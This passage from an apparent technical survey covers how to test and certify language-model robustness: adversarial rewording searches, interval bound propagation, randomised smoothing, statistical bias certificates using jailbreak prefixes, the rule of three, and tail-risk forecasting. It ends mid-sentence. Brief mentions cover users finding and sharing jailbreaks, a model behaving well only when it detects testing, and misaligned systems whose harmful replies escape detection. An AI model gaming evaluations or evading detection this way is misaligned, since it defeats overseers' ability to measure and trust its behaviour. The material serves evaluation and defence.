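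Training the paraphraser made it cause more errors, but about half of the increase came from more of its paraphrases being valid. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about common misconceptions, a single paraphrase caused an error 34% of the time before training and 55% after. These figures count only errors from valid paraphrases, meaning those that another language model judged to have kept the original meaning. The share of paraphrases that passed this check rose from 65% to 87%. Dividing the error rates by these shares gives roughly 53% and 63% per valid paraphrase. The same judge also supplied the reward during training, so the paraphraser may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

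### What a failure proves

If the changed prompt has the same right answer as the original, a single failure proves that the model can fail and sets a lower bound on the worst possible harm. For example, if a search finds a prompt that makes a chatbot recommend ten times the correct dose, the worst possible harm is at least that serious, however rarely it occurs.

A search can show that damaging inputs exist, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur. Suppose one model fails on one rewording in 100 and another on one in a million. A good search may find a failure in both, which would make them look equally weak, although users of the first would meet a failure 10,000 times as often. A success rate for the search has the same limitation. After TextFooler's search, BERT misclassified 88.5% of a set of short film reviews. That figure counts the reviews that had at least one damaging rewording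 or were misclassified to begin with, so it isn't the share of rewordings that cause an error.

The tester should also rerun a damaging prompt before she reports how bad it is. Suppose she tries 100 wordings five times each, and the model's true failure rate is 10% on each wording. There is a 58% chance that the model will fail three or more times out of five on at least one of them. That wording will seem to expose a serious weakness, but on new runs the model will fail on it 10% of the time, as it does on the others.

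Some guided methods do produce a probability, because they keep account of how far they have departed from random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one called multilevel splitting. Let $s(V)$ be a score for a random input $V$, with a failure whenever the score reaches $\tau$. The method sets a rising series of thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = \tau$, with $L_0 = -\infty$, and uses the identity

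$$\Pr\big(s(V) \ge \tau\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s(V) \ge L_k \mid s(V) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

At each threshold, the method discards the inputs that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies at random, so that they again represent the inputs above that threshold. If a tenth of the inputs present at each of four thresholds pass it, the failure rate is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000, and no step requires estimating a probability smaller than a tenth.

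*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does something similar while a model is generating text. It repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards partial texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Both methods need a stated distribution to start from, and their estimates apply only to that distribution. Both also work better if the score rises gradually as samples get closer to a failure.

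### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no damaging inputs shows only that this method failed within this budget. Obadinma and Zhu's results show how much the method matters. In one test, DeepSeek-R1 solved the door puzzle step by step, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. It succeeded 99% of the time with the original names and 85% with names from a basic version of the search. Three improvements to the search's training lowered this to 53%. Someone who had only the basic version would have thought the system fairly robust. One run of a search is a weak test, because even the improved version's results had a spread of about 9 points when the training was repeated.

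Testers can learn more about how well a search finds failures by reporting its results at several budgets. Suppose it finds damaging inputs for 4% of questions after 10 runs each and 11% after 100. If the figure rises to 19% after 1,000 runs, a larger budget would probably find more. If it stays at 11%, either few failures remain or the method is stuck, and the tester can't tell which from these results. The budget should include any runs used to train the search, or a trained method will seem to need fewer runs than it does.

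A second, different method can help tell these cases apart. In the table of planning results, random words hurt o4-mini's performance more than the untrained model's names did on the door puzzle, but less on the task of going to an object. A tester who used only one method would have missed the larger weakness on one of the two tasks. Evaluations of safety training with fixed attacks have overstated robustness compared with evaluations that adapted the attacks to the defence.

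The overlap between the failures two methods find also gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose one method breaks 40 questions, another breaks 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second method found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all breakable questions, there are $30/0.6 = 50$ of them, and the two methods together have found 46. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The calculation assumes the methods are independent, but both tend to find the easiest failures, so the true number is probably higher than 50.

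Planting faults measures more directly how well a search finds them. A colleague trains a copy of the model to fail under certain conditions, for example whenever a dose question contains two particular synonyms, and doesn't tell the tester what they are. If the tester's search finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate is about 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. If it finds none, its failure to break the real model is very weak evidence that the model has no such faults. The planted faults should vary in difficulty, and some should show no sign until every condition is met, because a step-by-step search is most likely to miss those. The 70% applies only to faults that someone thought of planting, and the model's own faults may be harder to find.

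## Can robustness be proved for every input in a region?

A search that finds no damaging wording does not prove that none exists. For some sets of wordings, a tester can settle the question with a certificate, a guarantee about a model's behaviour on a precisely defined set or distribution of inputs. Some certificates are mathematical proofs, and others hold at a stated confidence, such as 95%.

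Suppose ten words in a film review can each stay as they are or be replaced by any of eight permitted synonyms. The review then has $9^{10}$ versions, or about 3.5 billion. Running a classifier on all of them at 1,000 per second would take 40 days. A proof can establish that every version gets the same rating without running the classifier on each one. The set of versions that the proof covers is called the certified region.

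### Interval bound propagation

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues produced such proofs with interval bound propagation, a technique from image recognition. At each step where a network would normally compute one number, the technique computes a range that is certain to contain that number for every permitted version of the text. If the whole range for the final score is on the correct side of the decision boundary, every version gets the right label.

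In a toy example, a classifier represents each word by two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and rates a review as positive if the score $x_1 - x_2$ is above zero. The word "good" has two permitted replacements.

| Word | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| decent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| fine | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The method first finds the range of each number, which is 3 to 4 for $x_1$ and 1 to 2 for $x_2$. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of the range for each number with a positive weight and the upper end for each number with a negative weight. The lowest possible score is therefore $3 - 2 = 1$, which is above zero, so the method certifies the positive rating for all three words.

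Now suppose the classifier has two more layers before the score:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad k_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2), \quad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2).$$

Together these layers leave the inputs unchanged, with $k_1 = x_1$ and $k_2 = x_2$, but the computed ranges get wider. $h_1$ runs from 4 to 6 and $h_2$ from 1 to 3, which gives 2.5 to 4.5 for $k_1$ and 0.5 to 2.5 for $k_2$. The lower bound on the score $k_1 - k_2$ is now 0, so the method can no longer certify robustness, even though all three words still score at least 1. Another pair of layers like this would lower the bound to −2.

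The lower bound of 2.5 for $k_1$ combines $h_1 = 4$ with $h_2 = 1$. Only "decent" gives $h_1 = 4$, and only "fine" gives $h_2 = 1$, so no word gives both. The ranges don't record how the numbers depend on one another, and every layer can add more impossible combinations.

Attention has the same problem. Suppose three positions have attention scores between −1 and 1. A position's weight is largest when its own score is 1 and the other two are −1, which gives

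$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 2e^{-1}} = 0.79.$$

The method then allows all three weights to be 0.79 at once, for a total of 2.36, although attention weights always add up to 1. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grew exponentially with depth.

When the bounds are tight enough, however, the method can prove robustness with little computation. For ten words with eight synonyms each, it looks up 90 word vectors and makes one pass through the network, with two numbers at each step instead of one. Jia and colleagues took 5 seconds to compute certificates for 1,000 film reviews, which had a median of $10^{31}$ permitted versions each. A genetic search, which repeatedly changes and combines damaging versions, took over three hours on the same reviews.

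Together, the search and the proof bound the classifier's true accuracy against the worst permitted version of each review. Its accuracy against the search is the upper limit, and the share of reviews for which there is a proof is the lower limit. For an ordinary convolutional network, a small model that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time, the upper limit was 7.9% and the lower limit was 0.1%. In one case, changing "found" to "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" turned a negative rating into a positive one.

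Jia and colleagues then trained the same type of network to keep its worst-case bound low. This raised the limits on its worst-case accuracy to 75.0% and 74.2%, leaving almost no uncertainty, but accuracy on unchanged reviews fell from 89% to 81%. They also trained a network on randomly altered reviews. The search reduced its accuracy to 35.2%, but the method could certify only 0.3%, so its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between the two. A missing certificate can mean that the model fails on some version of a review or that the bounds are too loose.

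### Randomised smoothing

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided the problem of depth by treating the classifier as a black box. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a review and replaces each word at random with one from a set of related words, which may include the original. It runs the classifier $f$ on every copy and returns the most common label. This voting procedure is the smoothed classifier:

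$$g(x) = \arg\max_c p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = \Pr\big(f(Z) = c\big),$$

where $Z$ is a random copy of the review $x$ and $p_c(x)$ is the share of votes for label $c$.

If someone changes "good" to "fine", the copies come from a slightly different pool. Suppose each of the two words has a set of 100 related words and the sets have 99 words in common. Then 99% of the random choices for that position could have come from either set. With ten words changed, at least $0.99^{10}$ of the copies, or 90.4%, could have come from either pool. No label's share of the vote can therefore change by more than

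$$q = 1 - 0.99^{10} = 0.096.$$

In the worst case, the right label $y$ loses this much and the runner-up $b$ gains it. The review is therefore certified if

$$p_y(x) - p_b(x) - 2q > 0.$$

With a vote of 80% to 20%, the margin is $0.60 - 0.19 = 0.41$, and the certificate covers every version of the text that can be made with permitted synonyms. If the sets had only 95 words in common, $q$ would be 0.40 and the same vote would not be enough for a certificate.

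Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, because there are too many possible copies. Ye and colleagues estimated them from 5,000 copies and subtracted an allowance for sampling error. For $n$ copies, $m$ labels and an error probability $\delta$, it is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln m}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 copies, two labels and $\delta = 0.01$, the allowance is 0.046, so the margin of 0.41 is easily large enough. If the smoothed classifier is not robust for a given review, the chance of a false certificate is at most 1%. That limit applies to each review separately, so the 1,250 reviews in the test could include about a dozen false certificates.

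The number of related words involves a compromise, as the results for a convolutional network on film reviews show.

| Largest set of related words | Accuracy on unchanged reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets overlap too little to give many certificates, while large sets contain barely related words, so the random copies lose the meaning of the review. Jia and colleagues had found that meaning is quickly lost along chains of synonyms. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one chain linked 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

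The method also worked with BERT. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT model's accuracy on film reviews from 91% to 20.1%, while the smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. When the method was used with a convolutional network on Amazon product reviews, which had five possible labels, certified accuracy was only 24.92%. These figures depend on the list of permitted synonyms. For example, the interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of film reviews in their own test and 79.74% in the later comparison, which defined synonyms differently.

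The certificate applies only to the vote, so a company that runs the original classifier once per review gets no guarantee. To get one, it would have to run the classifier on thousands of altered copies of each review. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) rejects smoothing because it would increase the computation needed to run a large language model by orders of magnitude.

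In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to GPT-3.5, an old model, with 1,000 altered copies of each text. The certified radius, which is the number of words that can change without changing the answer, averaged 1.58 for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news stories and 1.16 for arithmetic word problems.

An example shows why such radii are small. Suppose each copy keeps three of a text's ten words and replaces the rest. If one word is changed, 30% of copies keep it. If two are changed, 53% of copies keep at least one of them. In the standard calculation, the winning label's lead must exceed twice the share of copies that keep a changed word. For two changed words, that would require a lead of 107 percentage points, but even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 100.

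CluCERT obtains larger radii by multiplying that share by a stability factor between 0 and 1, so its guarantee depends on the factor being correct. The radius applies to a shortened text, from which a language model has removed the less important words, and changing the original text could affect which words it removes. Before counting the votes, the method also discards copies whose meaning seems to differ from the main group's. A change to the input could alter which copies remain, and it isn't clear that the bound allows for this.

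### Statistical certificates

For large language models, researchers have mostly given up on guarantees that cover every input. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, argue that some prompts will always produce biased replies, so it makes more sense to bound how often this happens. Their certificates give such bounds for a specified distribution of prompts.

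They took 250 unfinished sentences about professions and asked models to complete each one, once about a man and once about a woman. Before both prompts they put the same random prefix, drawn in one of three ways:

- a string of random tokens
- a known jailbreak (a text written to get around a model's safety training), mixed with instructions from other jailbreaks and with a few tokens changed at random
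- a jailbreak with random noise added to its embeddings, which is possible only for models whose internals are accessible

A bias detector then compared the two replies. Each certificate used 50 independently drawn prefixes for one pair of prompts. If $k$ of the 50 pairs of replies were unbiased, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval from $p_L$ to $p_U$ for the true probability of an unbiased pair, where

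$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(50, p_L) \ge k\big) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(50, p_U) \le k\big) = 0.025.$$

$\mathrm{Bin}(50, p)$ is the distribution of the number of unbiased pairs in 50 independent draws when each pair has probability $p$ of being unbiased. With 40 unbiased pairs, the interval runs from 0.66 to 0.90. With 50, the best result that 50 draws can give, it runs from 0.93 to 1.

GPT-4 was unbiased 99.8% of the time without a prefix and 99.9% with the main jailbreak in its original form, but its intervals averaged 0.80 to 0.96 with the mixed jailbreaks. Mistral 7B's intervals averaged 0.22 to 0.42, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 0.92 to 1. A certificate took one or two minutes for reasonably fast models. The open models had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and all the models tested are now out of date.

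This guarantee is much weaker than a proof for every prompt because, as Chaudhary and colleagues say, it describes average behaviour. A model could have an interval of 0.93 to 1 and still give biased replies every time it receives one particular prefix. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. The bias detector agreed with people in 76% of cases, and drawing more prompts would not correct its mistakes. Mathematically, such a certificate is an ordinary confidence interval. Unlike a typical benchmark score, it comes with an exact definition of the prompts and a procedure that draws them independently.

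### Certifying generated text

Two methods from 2025 provide guarantees about all the replies a model might give to a single prompt. *BEAVER* calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that a reply obeys a rule, such as not revealing an email address. It explores possible replies token by token, and separately adds up the probabilities of those that obey the rule and those that break it. If the totals are 70% for obeying and 20% for breaking, the remaining 10% is unresolved, so the probability that the model obeys the rule is between 70% and 80%. The calculation doesn't use sampling, so it can include rare violations that repeated runs would probably miss.

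The tester can run the program until every unresolved partial reply has a probability below some limit, but if there are many of them, their combined probability can still be large. With a limit of one in 1,000, for example, 300 partial replies with a probability of one in 2,000 each would leave 15% of the total probability unresolved.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) limits the length of the reply and considers only the most likely tokens at each step. It treats every partial text as a state in a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities, and checks for properties such as bias or copyright violation. These limits can exclude much of what the model might write. If the tokens kept at each step have 95% of the probability, the texts that remain after 20 tokens have $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of the probability.

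Neither method covers a change in the prompt. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined *BEAVER* with random sampling of prompts. It found with 95% confidence that, under an adversarial prompt distribution, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information.

Lumos is a programming language for defining prompt distributions. To test conversations, for example, a tester can link harmful questions with related meanings in a graph and draw random paths through it. Each path is a conversation in which every question follows naturally from the last. Chaudhary and colleagues also applied this approach to images and found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets pictures, gave safe answers at most 10% of the time when advising a self-driving car on right turns in the rain. They say independent random sampling is the only formal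 method they know of for certifying such systems, because proofs based on a network's internals don't scale to large models and require access that companies don't give.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies models against random changes that should not affect the meaning, which are closer to ordinary rewording. It does this for individual examples and for a population of them. It also finds that such changes shift a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction, and that correcting for this shift, without retraining the model, increases the number of examples it can certify. It leaves long replies for future work.

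### The dispute over the region

All 3.5 billion versions of the film review have the same number of words in the same positions. A region built this way for the paracetamol question could include "acetaminophen" in place of "paracetamol", but not a version that starts with "At 12.5 mg per kg" or a parent's hurried "para dose 20kilo kid". The main objection to certified regions is that researchers choose them because the mathematics is manageable, and that the regions leave out most of the ways people rephrase a request.

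Researchers in the field accept much of this. Chaudhary and colleagues call regions based on word lists "toy specifications" and consider them useless for systems open to the public. Jia and colleagues describe robustness to word substitution as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a model that truly understands language. Their proofs do not cover added or deleted words.

The objection holds whether the region contains a thousand versions or 3.5 billion. If only 3% of customers' rewordings consist entirely of substitutions from the list, the certificate applies to only that 3%. Some versions in the region may also deserve a different answer, because the synonym lists come from similarities between word vectors. TextFooler used the same kind of evidence when it changed a film's "ride" to a "motorbike". A classifier that correctly responded to a real change of meaning would be denied a certificate.

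Statistical certificates are more flexible, because testers can draw prompts from any source, including logs of real use. But the results depend on the distribution they choose. GPT-4's intervals on the profession sentences averaged 0.92 to 1 with random-token prefixes, well above those with the mixed jailbreaks. Neither result measures how often customers would receive a biased reply, since few of them type either kind of prefix.

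Chaudhary and colleagues defend narrow specifications by arguing that they correspond to meaningful real-world scenarios. This argument is most convincing when the system restricts what people can enter. Suppose a hospital form lets a nurse choose one of 40 drugs and enter a weight from 3.0 to 120.0 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, and software inserts both into a fixed prompt. At one prompt per second, the hospital could run all 46,840 possible prompts in 13 hours.

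A proof becomes useful when there are too many combinations to test one by one. A form with ten fields and nine options each allows 3.5 billion combinations. Interval bounds might cover all of them if a small classifier processes the form. For a large language model, the hospital could instead test a random sample of past entries and calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate. That interval would apply to future patients as long as their entries remained similar.

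However, the proof covers every possible input only if users can't enter anything outside the region. If the form also has a box for free-text notes, a nurse can enter text that the proof doesn't cover. A spammer has even more reason to go outside the region, and if a filter is certified only against synonym swaps, they can do so by misspelling a word or adding a sentence.

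## What does a test run without failures say about untested inputs?

A hospital that lets nurses type free text can't prove that its chatbot handles everything they might enter, so it has to rely on a sample. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 past questions at random, runs each one once and finds no wrong answers. The failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 wrong answers over 10 million similar questions.

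### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the failure rate, the probability that a prompt drawn from the test distribution leads to a failure. The chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

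$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, fewer than one in twenty test runs of $n$ inputs would finish without failures. So after a run without failures, $3/n$ is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. This is called the rule of three. The 99% bound is $4.6/n$.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
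| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 10 |

The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A chatbot that never fails would get a bound of 0.3% from 1,000 tests, and one that fails on one question in 10,000 would get the same bound nine times out of ten. A single failure among the 1,000 tests raises the bound to 0.47%. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 1,580 tests to reach a bound of 0.3%.

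### Dependent tests, missed failures and changed models

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. The 1,000 prompts might instead be 50 questions in 20 wordings each. If the chatbot's failures depend only on the question, the tester has effectively run only 50 tests, and the bound is $3/50$, or 6%. If wording matters too, the bound is between 0.3% and 6%, but a run without failures can't show whether failures cluster. The safe choice is to count each question once and call it a failure if any of its wordings fails. The 6% bound then holds however closely the wordings are related, provided that the 50 questions are drawn independently.

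The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If her judge, human or automatic, catches only a share $s$ of them, she sees failures at the rate $sp$, and the bound becomes

$$p \le \frac{3}{sn}.$$

A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the bound to 0.6%. She can measure $s$ by giving the judge replies she knows are wrong. If it catches all 20, the same reasoning as before puts $s$ at 0.86 or more, and the bound rises only to 0.35%. Her confidence in this figure is 90%, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. But the 20 replies cover only the mistakes she thought of. If the judge never notices when a reply confuses milligrams with micrograms, no number of tests will reveal that mistake. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system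 could produce harmful replies that escape detection.

A test run without failures also applies only to the version of the model tested, with the same instructions and settings. Suppose test 600 fails, the developer retrains the model, and the remaining 400 tests pass. Only those 400 are random tests of the new model, so the bound is $3/400$, or 0.75%. Repeating the first 600 prompts adds little if the developer used them to design the fix, because the model may now do unusually well on them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make conventional software. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

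### When use differs from testing

The tester can still say something if real use differs from her tests by a limited amount. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in testing, $Q(x)$ its probability in use, and $f(x)$ the probability that the model fails on it. Suppose no prompt is more than $w$ times as frequent in use as in testing, so that $Q(x) \le wP(x)$ for every $x$. Since $f(x)$ is never negative,

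$$\sum_x Q(x) f(x) \;\le\; \sum_x wP(x) f(x) \;=\; w \sum_x P(x) f(x).$$

The left side is the failure rate in use, and the sum on the far right is the failure rate in testing. The first is therefore at most $w$ times the second. It reaches that limit only if all the failures come from the prompts whose frequency grows by the largest factor from testing to use.

The hospital's questions might fall into three groups:

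| Kind of question | Share of tests | Share of use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 90% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Terse notes | 9% | 40% | 4.4 |
| Dictation with transcription errors | 1% | 10% | 10 |

Here $w$ is 10, so 1,000 tests without failures give a bound of 3% on the failure rate in real use. The bound is so weak because only ten of those tests used dictated questions. With 500, 400 and 100 tests in the three groups, $w$ would have been 1 and the bound 0.3%.

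This calculation assumes that within each group, every prompt is as common in use as in testing. The tester can't check this for each prompt, because most long prompts appear once or never in any log. A question about a drug released after the test had no chance of being drawn, so no finite $w$ covers it.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) consider a more troubling case, in which a model behaves well only when it detects clues that it is being tested. If real prompts contain clues that never appear in test prompts, a test run without failures again puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

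### Why a user who searches escapes the bound

Suppose a share $p$ of test prompts always makes the model fail, and the rest never do. A user who wants a harmful reply finds some of the failing prompts and sends only those. They made up at most a share $p$ of the tests, so at least one of them is now at least $1/p$ times as frequent as in the tests. Then $w \ge 1/p$, and the upper bound $wp$ on this user's failure rate is at least 1, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

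This is true whether the failing prompts are one in a thousand or one in a billion. Rarity only makes them harder to find, and once one user publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it without searching. The tester also could not have learned of these prompts from a log collected before release, because the user chooses each prompt in response to the released model's replies.

### Older limits on testing for very high reliability

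Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Critical flight systems commonly had to have a failure probability of about $10^{-9}$ for a flight of up to ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend such a strict requirement because, even at $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to confirm such a low failure probability by testing. A system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing in ten hours runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before it fails. A tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. One failure would still not be enough for a precise estimate. By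 the rule of three, a tester would need $3 \times 10^{10}$ hours of testing without a failure to have 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

Fixing faults doesn't reduce the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They assumed that each further fix would reduce it by the same factor. On that assumption, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

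Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and matters less when fixed. After the 40th failure in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After the 130th, it was 70 times the average. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

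They also point out that software lacks the continuity that other engineers rely on. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will normally hold 40, so a test at an extreme load covers the loads below it. Software fails on particular combinations of events, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing a similar one. Likewise, a language model that passes a test with one prompt may fail with a similar prompt.

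Past success is also weak evidence about a much longer future. If the tester initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that $m$ further tests will all pass after $n$ have passed:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is about one half, and the chance that the next 10 million are all clean is about one in 10,000. These figures are based on a pessimistic starting assumption. Good evidence about how a system works could justify a more optimistic one, but such evidence is hard to find for a language model.

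Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that one can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that a tester can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, confirming the aircraft figure takes 1.3 years instead of a million years. Chatbots partly fit this exception, because a tester can run many copies at once. At 1,000 prompts per second, she would need 35 days to complete the 3 billion failure-free runs that bound the failure rate at one in a billion. She would also need 3 billion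 independent prompts that resemble real use, and a reliable way to judge every reply. At one cent to run and judge each prompt, the tests would cost $30 million, and she would have to repeat them after the next model update.

### Behaviour seen only once

The rule of three concerns only failures. A tester might also want to know how likely the next reply is to be of a kind she hasn't seen before. Suppose she sorts the replies to 1,000 prompts into kinds, such as giving a single dose, giving a daily maximum, asking for the child's age or refusing, and 12 kinds occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next reply will be of a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

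To see why, she can compare any one of the 1,000 tests with the other 999. Its kind would be new only if it occurred exactly once among the 1,000, which is true of 12 tests.

The algebra is short. Let kind $i$ have probability $p_i$, and let $M_n$ be the total probability of all the kinds that $n$ tests have not shown. Kind $i$ stays unseen with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so

$$E[M_n] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n.$$

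With one more test, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is

$$E[f_1] = \sum_i (n+1)\, p_i (1-p_i)^n = (n+1)\,E[M_n].$$

Dividing by $n+1$ gives the chance of something new, and for large $n$ the tester can use the $n$ tests she already has. She doesn't need to assume how many unseen kinds there are. The estimate is rough, because another 1,000 tests might easily give 8 or 16 single occurrences instead of 12.

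Ecologists use such estimates to judge how many species a survey has missed. Marcel Böhme applied them to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. A programmer can define the kinds objectively, for example by which parts of the code an input runs, but free-text replies don't divide naturally into kinds. If the tester counts every differently worded reply as its own kind, nearly all 1,000 may be unique, and the estimate is close to 100%. If she uses only two kinds, "answered" and "refused", and has seen both many times, the estimate is zero. The same replies can therefore give almost any estimate, so she has to choose the categories before looking at the results.

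The 1.2% isn't a failure rate either, since most new kinds of reply may be harmless. If none of the 1,000 replies was a failure, the rule of three already gives a stricter limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. The Good–Turing estimate also indicates that the tester hasn't yet seen the chatbot's full range of behaviour. Both methods need independent draws from a fixed distribution, so neither applies directly to prompts from a search that favours those that have just produced new kinds of reply.

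### Forecasting from near-failures

A test run without failures usually records only that each prompt passed. Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows an unwanted behaviour in response. Two prompts will almost certainly both pass a single test even if one produces a harmful reply once in a thousand tries and the other once in a trillion.

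Their method forecasts the riskiest prompts in a large deployment from the riskiest ones in a small test. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score is a straight-line function of that score. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

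Suppose the riskiest 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves from −8 to −4, and on the straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Expected riskiest prompt among | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-8}$ | Test |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Test |
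| 10,000 | $10^{-2}$ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1}$ | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would very probably produce no harmful replies here, but according to the forecast, a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include a prompt that gets a harmful reply one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests about each substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average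 of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

Most of these results concern the probability of the model producing one exact harmful sentence, because this can be computed from token probabilities without sampling. This measure excludes replies that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

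They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. For example, if a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The forecast depends on two strong assumptions. First, test prompts and real prompts must come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt to the model, and their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Second, the riskiest prompts in use must continue the pattern set by the riskiest ones in the test. If one user in 50,000 writes in a language that the safety training left out, the ten riskiest of 1,000 test prompts will probably include nothing in that language, so the forecast will not account for it.

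### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton address a narrower problem with a known answer. They took three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random strings of tokens from eight precisely defined distributions. The task was to estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token. They found the true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running more than 4 billion samples per distribution. Each estimation method was limited to the equivalent of about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

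Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is common and corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only on prompts containing a word that occurs in one prompt in 100,000. The tester puts the word into half of her prompts, which makes it 50,000 times as common, so she counts each failure as 1/50,000 of a failure. If 200 out of 1,000 prompts fail, the estimated failure rate is

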